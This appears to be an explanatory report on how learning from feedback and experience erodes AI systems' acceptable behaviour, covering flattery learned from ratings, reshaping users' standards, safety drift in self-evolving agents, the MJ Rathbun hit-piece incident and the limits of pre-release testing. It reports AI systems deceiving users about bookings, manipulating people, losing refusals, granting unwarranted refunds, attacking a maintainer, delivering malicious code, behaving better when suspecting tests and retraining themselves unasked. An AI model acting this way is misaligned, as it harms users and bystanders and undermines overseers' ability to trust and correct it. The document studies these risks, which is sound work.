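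Because the users were simulated, it is hard to say how often this would happen in practice. No real booking service fails every time, and the researchers admit that their advice setting is unrealistic because the harmful choice always turns out to be pleasant. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues that found milder effects with real people. The experiment is strong evidence that ratings can teach a model to pick out susceptible people, but it gives little indication of how many people a product would harm.

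Products now give models plenty of information they can use to recognise people. In October 2026, researchers at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Past conversations with a different person also raised it, so the models were not only adapting to the individual. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. The Meta test did not train the models on anybody's ratings, but it shows that personal information already makes models more agreeable, a tendency that learning from ratings could strengthen.

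### Changing what people approve of

A machine can also raise its ratings by changing people's standards instead of meeting them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this possibility mathematically. In simplified form, a machine that tries to maximise people's approval over time is maximising

total = Σ R(mₜ, aₜ)

or in words: the sum of each day's reward, where a is what the machine does that day and m is the state of mind in which people judge it. The difficulty is that what the machine does today can affect people's state of mind tomorrow.

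Suppose staff expect the office robot to knock and wait, and give it +1 a day when it does. If it walks straight in, they give it −3 a day. After five days, they stop expecting a knock, notice only that their parcels arrive sooner, and give the robot +2 a day. Over 60 days, walking in earns 5 × (−3) + 55 × 2 = 95, while knocking earns 60. Walking in has the higher total from the 26th day.

The outcome depends entirely on whose standards count:

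| Conduct over 60 days | By staff's standards each day | By their original standards | By their standards at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks and waits | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Walks straight in | 95 | −180 | 120 |

Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which people can move from one state of mind to another but can't return. They prove that if people's average approval after the change is higher than the machine could ever get without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change.

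A short-sighted robot would be safe in this example, because it would compare −3 with +1 and knock. But short-sightedness does not protect people in general. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but later loses the site its users' trust. A system that considers only the next click will keep choosing clickbait.

Two studies give some evidence for parts of the process by which a machine might reshape its users' standards to improve its ratings. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, the model steered simulated users towards a harmful choice because they gave better ratings afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation could change how real people judged their own conduct. Neither study observed the whole process in a machine in service.

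Changing people's standards isn't always wrong, either. Suppose the robot leaves all the parcels on the ground floor. Staff grumble for five days, at −3 a day, and then find that they enjoy the walk, at +2. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would think better of this robot than of the one that barged in. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that the mathematics can show that a machine has an incentive to change people, but not whether the change is legitimate.

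### Remedies for misleading feedback

*A wider panel of raters* replaces the opinion of the person an answer flatters with the opinions of people who have no stake in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared existing sets of human ratings to see how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points.

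This is encouraging, but the two groups judged different examples under different instructions, so the variety of the raters may not explain the result. The comparison also covers only what people prefer, not how a model behaves after training on those preferences. Some problems would remain with any panel. Its members can't see a failed booking unless somebody shows it to them, and raters in five countries don't know what people on the third floor expect of a delivery robot.

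*Delayed judgment* lets people see how a machine's action turned out before they rate it. Someone who praised the booking assistant on Monday will feel differently about it at the airport on Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar benefit as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

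These are mostly plans and reasons rather than measured results, and delay may not be enough. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made participants more likely to say they would return, so a measure of long-term use could also reward flattery. Delay also gives a machine time to change the people who will judge it. In the table, walking straight in scores highest when staff judge the whole 60 days by the standards they have at the end.

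*Feedback from third parties* addresses harm to people other than the user. For instance, the office robot could have a second button by the lift for those people. Cheng and colleagues used outsiders' verdicts from a forum to identify thousands of posts in which a model should not simply have taken the user's side. Training a machine on such verdicts would be a further step. The forum's members heard only one side of each quarrel, and their verdicts reflect the norms of one online community.

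Williams and colleagues tried a language model as the third party, using it to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. This was harder for the judge to detect, even though the researchers had told it that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

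A judge can also share the weakness it is supposed to correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that were likely to favour flattery, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions stressed them. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that played the same values down. Human third parties have no such instructions, but they may have their own motives. For example, anyone could talk to Tay, including people who wanted to spoil it.

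*Discounting feedback that the machine has influenced* is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the machine's incentive to change people's standards. The robot could judge itself by the standards staff had when it arrived. Walking straight in would then score −180, so it would keep knocking. But it would still knock after staff had sensibly decided they preferred an open-door policy, a problem Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*.

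Alternatively, the robot could use the standards people would have had without it. An office might estimate these from people on a floor that the robot never visits. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives the robot no credit for good influence, such as persuading people to enjoy the walk. A stricter rule would forbid the robot to do anything that changes people's standards, but in many of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only way to follow that rule is to do nothing. They compare eight ways of choosing whose standards count and find a serious flaw in each. Their argument is theoretical and uses small constructed examples, so it shows what can go wrong with each choice but not how often.

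It is also hard to tell which feedback the machine has influenced. If staff stop complaining about the robot, they may have grown used to its bad manners, or the robot may have improved. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of a related danger in language models, where indiscriminately reducing users' influence can also stop a model from revising its answer when the user is right. The office robot would make the same mistake if it dismissed every complaint as a product of its own influence.

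## How further learning can undo acceptable behaviour

A machine can lose a socially acceptable behaviour while it learns something else. Suppose the office robot has learned to wait outside meetings and then spends a month learning shorter routes, with no further training on meetings. By the end of the month it may have started entering meetings, because the same network controls both its choice of route and its response to closed doors, and the changes that shortened its routes also altered that response.

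*Drift* occurs when learning or accumulated experience unintentionally moves a machine's behaviour away from what people found acceptable. Unlike the flattery that chatbots learned from misleading ratings, drift can happen even when the feedback is accurate, for example when the robot's new routes really are shorter.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how ordinary use could weaken an assistant's refusals. Many people who type "ignore previous instructions" are annoyed developers with legitimate work. An assistant that learns from users' satisfaction therefore learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. It then also complies with the occasional person who has a bad purpose, even though nobody has attacked it. The scenario is hypothetical, but experiments with agents have produced the same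 kind of loss.

### Telling drift from adaptation

A change in behaviour is legitimate adaptation when it follows a change in what the affected people accept. For example, the robot might go from speaking up at 70% of open doors to 20% after a new team moves in that dislikes being spoken to. If the old team had stayed and still liked a greeting, but the robot made the same change because it had learned that silent deliveries take ten seconds less, that would be drift.

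The two robots could be identical, including all their weights. They differ only in the people around them, so measuring the robots alone cannot show which one has gone wrong.

Engineers often measure how far a decision rule has moved by its *KL divergence* from the original:

KL = Σ new(a) × ln(new(a) / old(a))

or in words: for each action a, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the action has become, and average these logarithms over the choices the new rule makes. The change from 70% to 20% gives 0.53, whether it is adaptation or drift. Suppose another robot used to park across the fire exit on one delivery in 1,000 and now does so on one in 100. Its divergence is only 0.014. An alarm based on distance would go off for the robot that had learned to be quiet and miss the one at the fire exit.

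A more useful question is whether the behaviour would have changed if the norm had stayed the same. Answering it takes evidence about the people as well as the machine, and the easiest way to get that evidence may be to ask people on the third floor whether they still like being greeted. A change can also be partly adaptation and partly drift. A robot that learns from the new team on the third floor to stay silent has adapted, but if it then stays silent on the fourth floor too, where people enjoy a chat, it has drifted there.

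Even a complete record of the machine's changes may not reveal drift. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the criterion for selecting updates may itself have changed. If a delivery robot once wrote itself a note that a good delivery is a fast one, every later change that saves time will appear in its log as an improvement.

### How agents lost their caution while improving at their work

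Shao and colleagues call harmful change of this kind "misevolution", and they tested for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. In most of the experiments, they compared an agent's responses to harmful requests before and after it got better at ordinary work. Refusing to write a virus is very different from everyday manners such as knocking on doors. But nearly everyone agrees that an agent should refuse, so a loss of this behaviour is easy to measure and hard to excuse as adaptation.

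The memory test used a coding agent built on Alibaba's large language model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on real software faults for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With its strategies in the prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its success rate on a sample of 50 software faults also rose, from 46% to 60%, so someone who checked only its coding performance would have seen an improvement.

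Workflow learning did similar damage to an agent built on another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B. The agent began with a single step in which the model wrote an answer. The program AFlow then spent 20 rounds searching for arrangements of steps that would improve the agent's results on programming exercises. In the best arrangement, the agent made three attempts and picked one. Its accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

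Shao and colleagues found that when the agent made three attempts at a request, the selecting step could choose a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, and the selecting step picks a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the agent refuses 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, which is close to the measured 5.6%. (This treats the attempts as independent, which three attempts by one model at the same request probably aren't.) If this is roughly what happened, the model still refused as often as before on each attempt, but the selecting step discarded refusals when another attempt gave an answer.

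Retraining the model itself caused a slower decline. In the Absolute-Zero method, a language model sets itself programming problems, solves them and trains on the results. Every model trained this way was less safe than its starting version. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps for 200 steps, its safety trended gradually downward. In one case, they looked through the training data and found only ordinary programming. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and retrains on tasks it has failed, lost specific habits. For example, it stopped avoiding phishing websites and clicked on them after training.

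The behaviour of a service agent with a memory worsened abruptly rather than gradually. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversation with customers and tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 50 but were much worse by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries per test are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely. Still, an inspector checking monthly might notice a gradual decline in time but miss a sudden one for weeks.

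Shao and colleagues also wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the memories showed a shortcut that had earned good ratings. They gave these memories to seven leading models, none of which had behaved unsafely without them. In one run, unsafe answers ranged from 14 out of 40 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a user with a gunshot wound asked for advice, Gemini offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which had pleased earlier patients in its memories. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance and explained that a life-threatening emergency overrides satisfaction scores.

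Across the seven models, 63 of 70 answers in customer service were unsafe, compared with 22 of 70 in finance. Shao and colleagues think that high stakes activate a model's safety training more strongly. If so, an office robot's manners are more likely to drift in this way than its refusal to help with a theft, because little of its daily work is high-stakes. The memories were artificial, though, so the result shows how agents behave given lopsided experience, but not how often they would acquire it.

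The results on tools are harder to interpret as drift, because they mostly lack a comparison with the agent's earlier behaviour. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it in a risky one. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It then used the same tool on medical records, where the privacy norms were stricter, and left in ages and postcodes that could identify the patients.

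### Partial repairs

The researchers tried a simple repair for each route:

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Model | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Tools | Refusals of code with hidden malware | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |

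For memory, the researchers told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. This reduced unsafe answers in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, and the coding agent fixed as many faults as before. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selecting step to avoid harmful answers, but somebody first had to find out that this step was the cause. For the model, they gave it extra training on 1,000 pairs of answers that illustrated safe behaviour. For tools, they told agents to assess code from the internet before adopting it. This had by far the largest effect, probably because the agents could already recognise much of the malware but had assumed that the code was safe.

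None of the first three repairs in the table returned the agent to its starting point. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. Later experiments suggest that the effect was not limited to these agents.

### Why harmless experience makes agents less careful

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents took notes on harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, while their weights stayed the same. Afterwards, all seven complied with more harmful requests on each of three tests. Claude's compliance rate rose from 17% to 23% on one web test and from 30.1% to 39% in the household. DeepSeek's rose from 48% to 61%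 and from 24.5% to 36.4% on the same two tests.

In another version, the agents kept taking notes during the test. Their compliance with harmful requests rose early, and no model returned to its original level. The problem was worse in runs of more than 800 steps.

Notes make a prompt longer, which can itself make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. On the web test, Claude's rate stayed at 17%, compared with 22% with notes from continuous learning. DeepSeek's was 49%, compared with 64%. The content of the notes must therefore have caused most of the change. Giving an agent more notes at once also made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

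Their explanation is that an agent learns how to act from notes about completed tasks, but not when to refrain. A household agent that has learned to light the stove has a procedure for lighting things, but the procedure doesn't cover what to leave unlit. The office robot would have the same problem. Its notes might describe 300 successful deliveries but not the time it rightly stayed out of a disciplinary hearing, because it only writes a note when it makes a delivery.

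Some of the apparent loss of caution was an increase in skill. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which an agent had gone from safe to unsafe. In 38.9% of Claude's household cases, the agent had not been careful to begin with. It had failed to complete the task because it formatted its output incorrectly, and the notes mainly taught it to use the right format.

Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests. A robot with many stored records of staying outside may likewise end up leaving every parcel on the side table.

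An agent can also lose rules by deleting them from its memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent which keeps the notes that improve its performance will gradually forget the ones that keep it safe. Suppose the robot has room for 100 notes and keeps those that contributed to the most successful deliveries. The note "Never park across the fire exit" has never made a delivery faster, so it is among the first the robot deletes, and the robot then has no record of the rule.

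A system that relies too much on past success, by contrast, promotes bad notes. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant whose users report that coffee cured their headaches. Each report is plausible and earns a good rating. After enough of them, the assistant recommends coffee in unsafe amounts to anyone with a headache.

The researchers tested this with 108 questions on subjects such as health and money, and gave each agent a memory that mixed sound notes with misleading ones. Each question came in three related versions, and the agent stored its answer after each round. In some runs, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. With these users, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of harmful answers rose from 85% to 89% over the three rounds, while without them it fell from 84% to 81%. The notes planted at the start therefore caused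 most of the harmful answers on these questions.

The users' feedback mattered more in a second set of tasks, where agents worked with software such as email. On these tasks, DeepSeek's rate rose from 73.5% to 94% with biased feedback and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. A safety instruction in the prompt helped on the questions, but the rate still rose from 56% to 62% with biased feedback. Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for correcting their own memories. It worked well for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, cutting its last-round rate with biased feedback from 83.1% to 26.9%, but much less well for DeepSeek, whose rate was 61%. The test is deliberately harsh, since not all real users punish caution.

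Retraining can make a model lose an earlier ability by overwriting the weights that ability depended on, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Safety may be especially easy to lose, since developers usually add it late and with comparatively little data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier findings that a model tends to revert towards what it learned from the much larger body of text used at the start of training. They also describe safe behaviour as a basin with sharp edges, where a model can move around with little harm until one more step takes it over the edge. How far the model has moved from its starting point is a poor warning, because the edge may be nearer in one direction than in another.

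The training method seems to matter as well as the data. Shao and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a model to imitate the correct solutions that the original had produced during self-training. The copy gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model that had learned from rewards. They suspect that the pressure to improve at a task is the main cause of the loss of safety, though they call the experiment preliminary.

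### The case of MJ Rathbun

The best-known incident outside the laboratory happened in February 2026, though it may not have been drift. An AI agent named MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. It later published an apology. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

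The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad access to a computer and online accounts. A text file, SOUL.md, described the agent's character and contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The file also contained the line "This file is yours to evolve", and OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. An agent that edits the file is learning during operation.

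It is unclear whether MJ Rathbun edited its own instruction file. Its anonymous operator claimed to have given it little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words, and did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech were added or changed. If the agent wrote them itself after weeks of arguing online, this would be drift through an instruction file. But some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, and the operator has a motive to play down their own part. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which could settle the matter, but the operator shared only one version.

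Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's activity supports the first possibility. It worked day and night for 59 hours, published the attack eight hours into that stretch, and apologised before it ended.

The 75% covers both drift and the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and the agent simply followed it, which a fixed machine could also have done. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the lines and the agent wrote others. It is therefore possible, but unproven, that the agent edited its own file.

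The apology doesn't show that the agent had learned a norm, either. The operator reports telling it to "act more professional" once complaints arrived, and the attack stayed online after the apology. Anthropic still cites the incident as a real-world warning sign, which is fair whoever wrote the agent's instruction file. Shambaugh notes that the instructions were tame and used none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

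Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) reports that an agent with access to its own model may retrain and replace it during routine maintenance without being told to.

### Training that preserves earlier behaviour

A natural precaution against drift is to penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Bach and colleagues tested this on three small models with between four and eight billion weights. They trained each model in turn on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, all of it harmless, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests after each stage. The averages were:

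| Training method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Separate directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selected fifth of the examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The penalty on distance hardly helped, and with Qwen3 the result was slightly worse than with no penalty.

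The last row is Bach and colleagues' own method, *sample selection*. Every training example has a *gradient*, which describes how the weights would have to change to fit that example better. Examples with larger gradients have more influence on the model. The method first drops examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low. From the rest, it keeps those whose gradients are closest to the median size, up to a fifth of the original batch. Random selection also uses a fifth of the examples, so the method's advantage over it comes from which examples it keeps, not from training on fewer.

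The models learned their tasks about as well as with ordinary training, or better, but the training took 51% more computation. The results varied a lot between stages and runs, especially for Llama, and did not match those of models that had no further training. In a related test, Qwen2.5 and Llama had complied with only 2.1% and 3.2% of harmful requests before any further training.

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless questions with very short answers. A model that usually writes a paragraph has to change a great deal to reply with one word, and it loses some of its caution in the process. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

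The examples that would most change a machine that learns norms are those that contradict its current behaviour. When a new team moves onto the third floor, its complaints would be such examples, so a robot that filtered them out this way would drift less but also adapt more slowly. Bach and colleagues did not test their method on norms that change.

*Orthogonal gradient projection* keeps all the examples and alters the direction of each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the formula

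g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

or in words: take the update g that the new training calls for, and subtract the part of it that lies along the protected directions U. To find those directions, they compute gradients on a small set of examples of what the model should keep.

Suppose the robot's decision rule has only two weights, and its manners depend on 0.6 × the first weight + 0.8 × the second. Training for speed would raise the first weight by 1 and leave the second alone, which would shift this sum by 0.6. Projection removes the part of the update that shifts the sum, leaving changes of +0.64 and −0.48 (0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0). The robot gets 64% of the gain in speed and its manners do not change. A penalty on distance might instead halve the original update, which would give the robot only 50% of the gain and still shift the sum by 0.3. Sun and colleagues also criticise such penalties for shrinking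 an update without removing the part that interferes.

In their experiments, however, they used projection to preserve models' general abilities, such as answering factual questions correctly, while training the models to be safer. The average gain across tests of safety and general ability rose from 33.98% to 42.74% on a Qwen2.5 model and from 19.74% to 32.98% on a Llama 3.1 model. A robot that keeps learning has to do the reverse and preserve its acceptable behaviour while it trains on tasks. The mathematics is the same in both directions, but the results may not carry over.

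Some methods do aim to preserve safety during further learning, as the robot needs. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) identifies the components of the weights that matter most for safety and freezes them while the model learns a new task. The method in the "separate directions" row of the table is also related to projection. It confines the changes for each new task to directions at right angles to earlier ones. It preserved safety best of the existing methods on all three models, although Qwen2.5 forgot more of its earlier tasks under it.

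Projection protects only the behaviour its examples cover, and the protection is approximate because the formula assumes that each update is small. Sun and colleagues recompute the protected directions at intervals as the model changes. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that screen content for harm, computes the safety-related directions once, before the new training, and keeps them fixed. Fixed directions would suit a ban on injuring people, but for a norm about greetings they would preserve whatever the office preferred on the day of release, even after the people who preferred it had left.

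Sample selection and projection both work on gradients, so they apply only when a model's weights change. They don't apply to the coding agent that stopped refusing half of its harmful requests, or to an agent that rewrites its own SOUL.md, because the weights stay the same in both cases.

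## Why tests of one version do not vouch for the next

Suppose testers found the office robot's manners acceptable in March, and the robot has learned from every delivery since. By June, it makes decisions somewhat differently from the version they tested, so the March results may no longer apply.

Engineers set out the reasoning from tests to use in an *assurance case*, a written argument, with its evidence, that a machine will behave as required. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, give the example of a pilotless aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. The network learned before release and is fixed in use. One claim in the case is that the nose wheel stays within two metres of the centre line, and they estimate the probability of this from simulated runs. For a fixed machine, an argument of this kind has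 three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testers examined this version and rarely or never saw it fail.
2. The test situations resemble the ones the machine meets in use.
3. The version in use is the version they tested.
4. So the machine will rarely fail in use.

Learning in operation removes the third premise. A robot that has retrained its network or written itself a note about room 214 is no longer the version that passed the tests. The new version may well be better, but the conclusion no longer follows without a new premise about how much the versions differ. Asaadi and colleagues warn that learning in operation can invalidate an accepted assurance case, because engineers usually write the case before release, on assumptions about how the machine will behave.

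The people in the office reason in much the same way, without the statistics. TAS Functionality Node's *Ethics* describes this as "naïve trust", in which people see a machine perform reliably for a while and assume it will continue to, even if they have no idea how it works. If the machine's function can change, its past actions become a poor guide to what it will do next. Such changes also undermine consent, because people agree to have a machine around based on what they know about it. For example, a colleague who was happy with the robot in March, when it knocked, did not agree to a robot that doesn't knock.

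*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case for an AI system state the model version and setting it applies to, and list events, such as a model update, that require a new assessment. This works for a model whose maker replaces it a few times a year, but a robot that retrains itself every night would need a new assessment after each retraining.

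*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system, and treats this as separate from making the change. According to this survey, existing methods show that engineers can adapt a system in an orderly way, but not that the updated parts keep every property of the old ones.

### What 3,000 clean trials are worth after 100 updates

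Suppose the robot makes 3,000 test deliveries and nobody objects to any of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000

If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and at a higher rate it would be smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure. At 40 deliveries a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean an objection about every 25 working days.

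The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above 0.1% would fail at least once in 95% or more of such test series. The probability that this particular robot's failure rate is 0.1% or lower also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to include such beliefs cautiously. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example a 90% chance that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then finds the lowest probability that the software will run without failure in future, given those beliefs and the test results. The model also assumes the third premise, because it gives the software a single failure probability that stays the same from the tests to future operation.

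Now let the robot learn. Suppose that each update shifts the probability of any outcome of an episode by at most 0.1 percentage points. An episode is one complete delivery, and "somebody objects" is one of its possible outcomes. Then

failure rate after k updates ≤ 0.1% + k × 0.1 percentage points

The last column of the table shows how long the updates would take at one every five hours, which is roughly how often Cursor retrains its coding model.

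| Updates since the tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | None |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2 days |
| 100 | 10.1% | 3 weeks |
| 999 | 100% | 7 months |

After 100 updates the testers can rule out only a failure rate above 10.1%, and after 999 they can rule out nothing.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every update raises the failure rate. If updates raised or lowered it at random, 100 of them would typically change it by about one percentage point. But nobody can count on the changes cancelling out, and they didn't in Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments.

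If there is no limit on how far an update can shift the outcomes, the old tests no longer bound those outcomes after even one update. The service agent that learned to associate refunds with high ratings got much worse within ten rounds of conversation. Three million failure-free trials beforehand would not have helped, because they would have tested the agent before it changed.

A limit of 0.1 points is also much stricter than it sounds. Engineers often restrict how far an update may move the decision rule, as measured by KL divergence. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts this into a limit on outcomes:

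largest shift in any probability ≤ √(KL / 2)

Guaranteeing a shift of at most 0.1 points in this way requires a divergence below 0.000002. The robot that began parking more often across the fire exit had a divergence of 0.014, which looked small but was 7,000 times that limit.

The limit must also cover the whole delivery. If a delivery involves 20 decisions and an update can shift each by 0.1 points, the update can shift the outcome by as much as 2 points. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that in robots controlled by large models, a single mistake in perception can spread through a long series of actions.

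The 10.1% also depends on several other assumptions. The test deliveries have to resemble real ones, and the testers have to notice every failure. The people, norms and corridors have to stay the same. The trials also have to be independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. Suppose the 3,000 deliveries went to 30 people, 100 each, and each person reacts the same way every time. The testers then have 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of people would object.

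Testing again in the office is slow, because 3,000 trials take 75 working days at 40 deliveries a day. If the robot updates itself every night, each version makes only 40 deliveries before the next replaces it. Even if all 40 succeed, the upper limit on that version's failure rate is 7.2%. For about the first 70 nights, the owner would do better to rely on the original tests and the limit on each update, provided that the updates really stay within that limit.

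### How much real versions can differ

Successive versions of real products can differ by far more than 0.1 points. The UK government's AI Security Institute put eight language models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%.

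These are developers' releases, and the training that separates them is much more than one night of learning. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. Still, anyone who had expected GPT-5.5's successors to match its clean record on the same exercises would have been wrong.

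The models' written reasoning suggests why one version's clean record may not hold for the next. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the reason in its written reasoning was mainly a practical obstacle. For GPT-6 Astra and several others, it was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable version may get past an obstacle that stopped its predecessor. Similarly, an office robot might never enter a meeting in 3,000 trials because it can't work the door handle. Testers couldn't use that record to predict whether the robot would stay out of meetings once it learned to open doors.

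A changed model therefore needs more tests than the ones that matter most for its job. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model that its developers kept training, says that an evaluation of such a model must show both what it can now do and what has changed since the starting version, so it has to cover a broad range of tasks. For the robot, that would mean checking its behaviour at the fire exit even after a month in which it learned only about greetings.

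### What acceptability adds to the problem

The aircraft's developers asked professional pilots how far from the runway's centre line was too far, and set the pass mark at two metres. Nobody can give a similar limit for how many people an office robot may irritate.

In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) found the same gap in driving, which has far more written rules. The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left promptly without cutting in. Learner drivers spend much of their training on what such phrases mean in particular cases, and the driving test largely checks that they interpret them as other people do. Nobody has a version of these rules that a machine could use to check its own driving. According to the paper, people also trust a machine to be safe only if they can see that it is, so a robot that has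 never touched anyone may still fail if people flinch when it passes.

Without a pass mark, the failure rate depends on what the testers decide to count. Suppose that in 3,000 deliveries nobody complained to the manager, but someone snapped at the robot on 12 deliveries and shut the door after it left on another 240. The failure rate is 0% if only complaints count, 0.4% if snapping also counts, and 8.4% if closed doors count too. Even if the testers agree on what to count, the overall rate could hide a problem for one person. If the same person received all 12 parcels that led to snapping, and no others, the robot is unacceptable to that person every time.

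Norms also change. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists changing cultural and social views among the reasons engineers may have to revise a machine's requirements after release. A test of manners combines a record of what the robot did with people's verdict on it. If the robot's behaviour is fixed, a change in norms makes only the verdict out of date. Its owner can show a new team a recording of the robot knocking and ask whether they mind, without testing the robot again. If the robot has been learning since then, the recording may no longer show how it behaves.

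A further difficulty is that the reactions of people in the test also train the machine. Four irritated answers were enough to stop the robot speaking up. If it learns throughout the test, each of the 3,000 deliveries could be a trial of a different version, and the final version will have made no deliveries. That version will also have learned from test subjects who may be volunteers on their best behaviour. The testers could switch the learning off during the test, but then they would be testing a fixed machine and releasing one that keeps changing.

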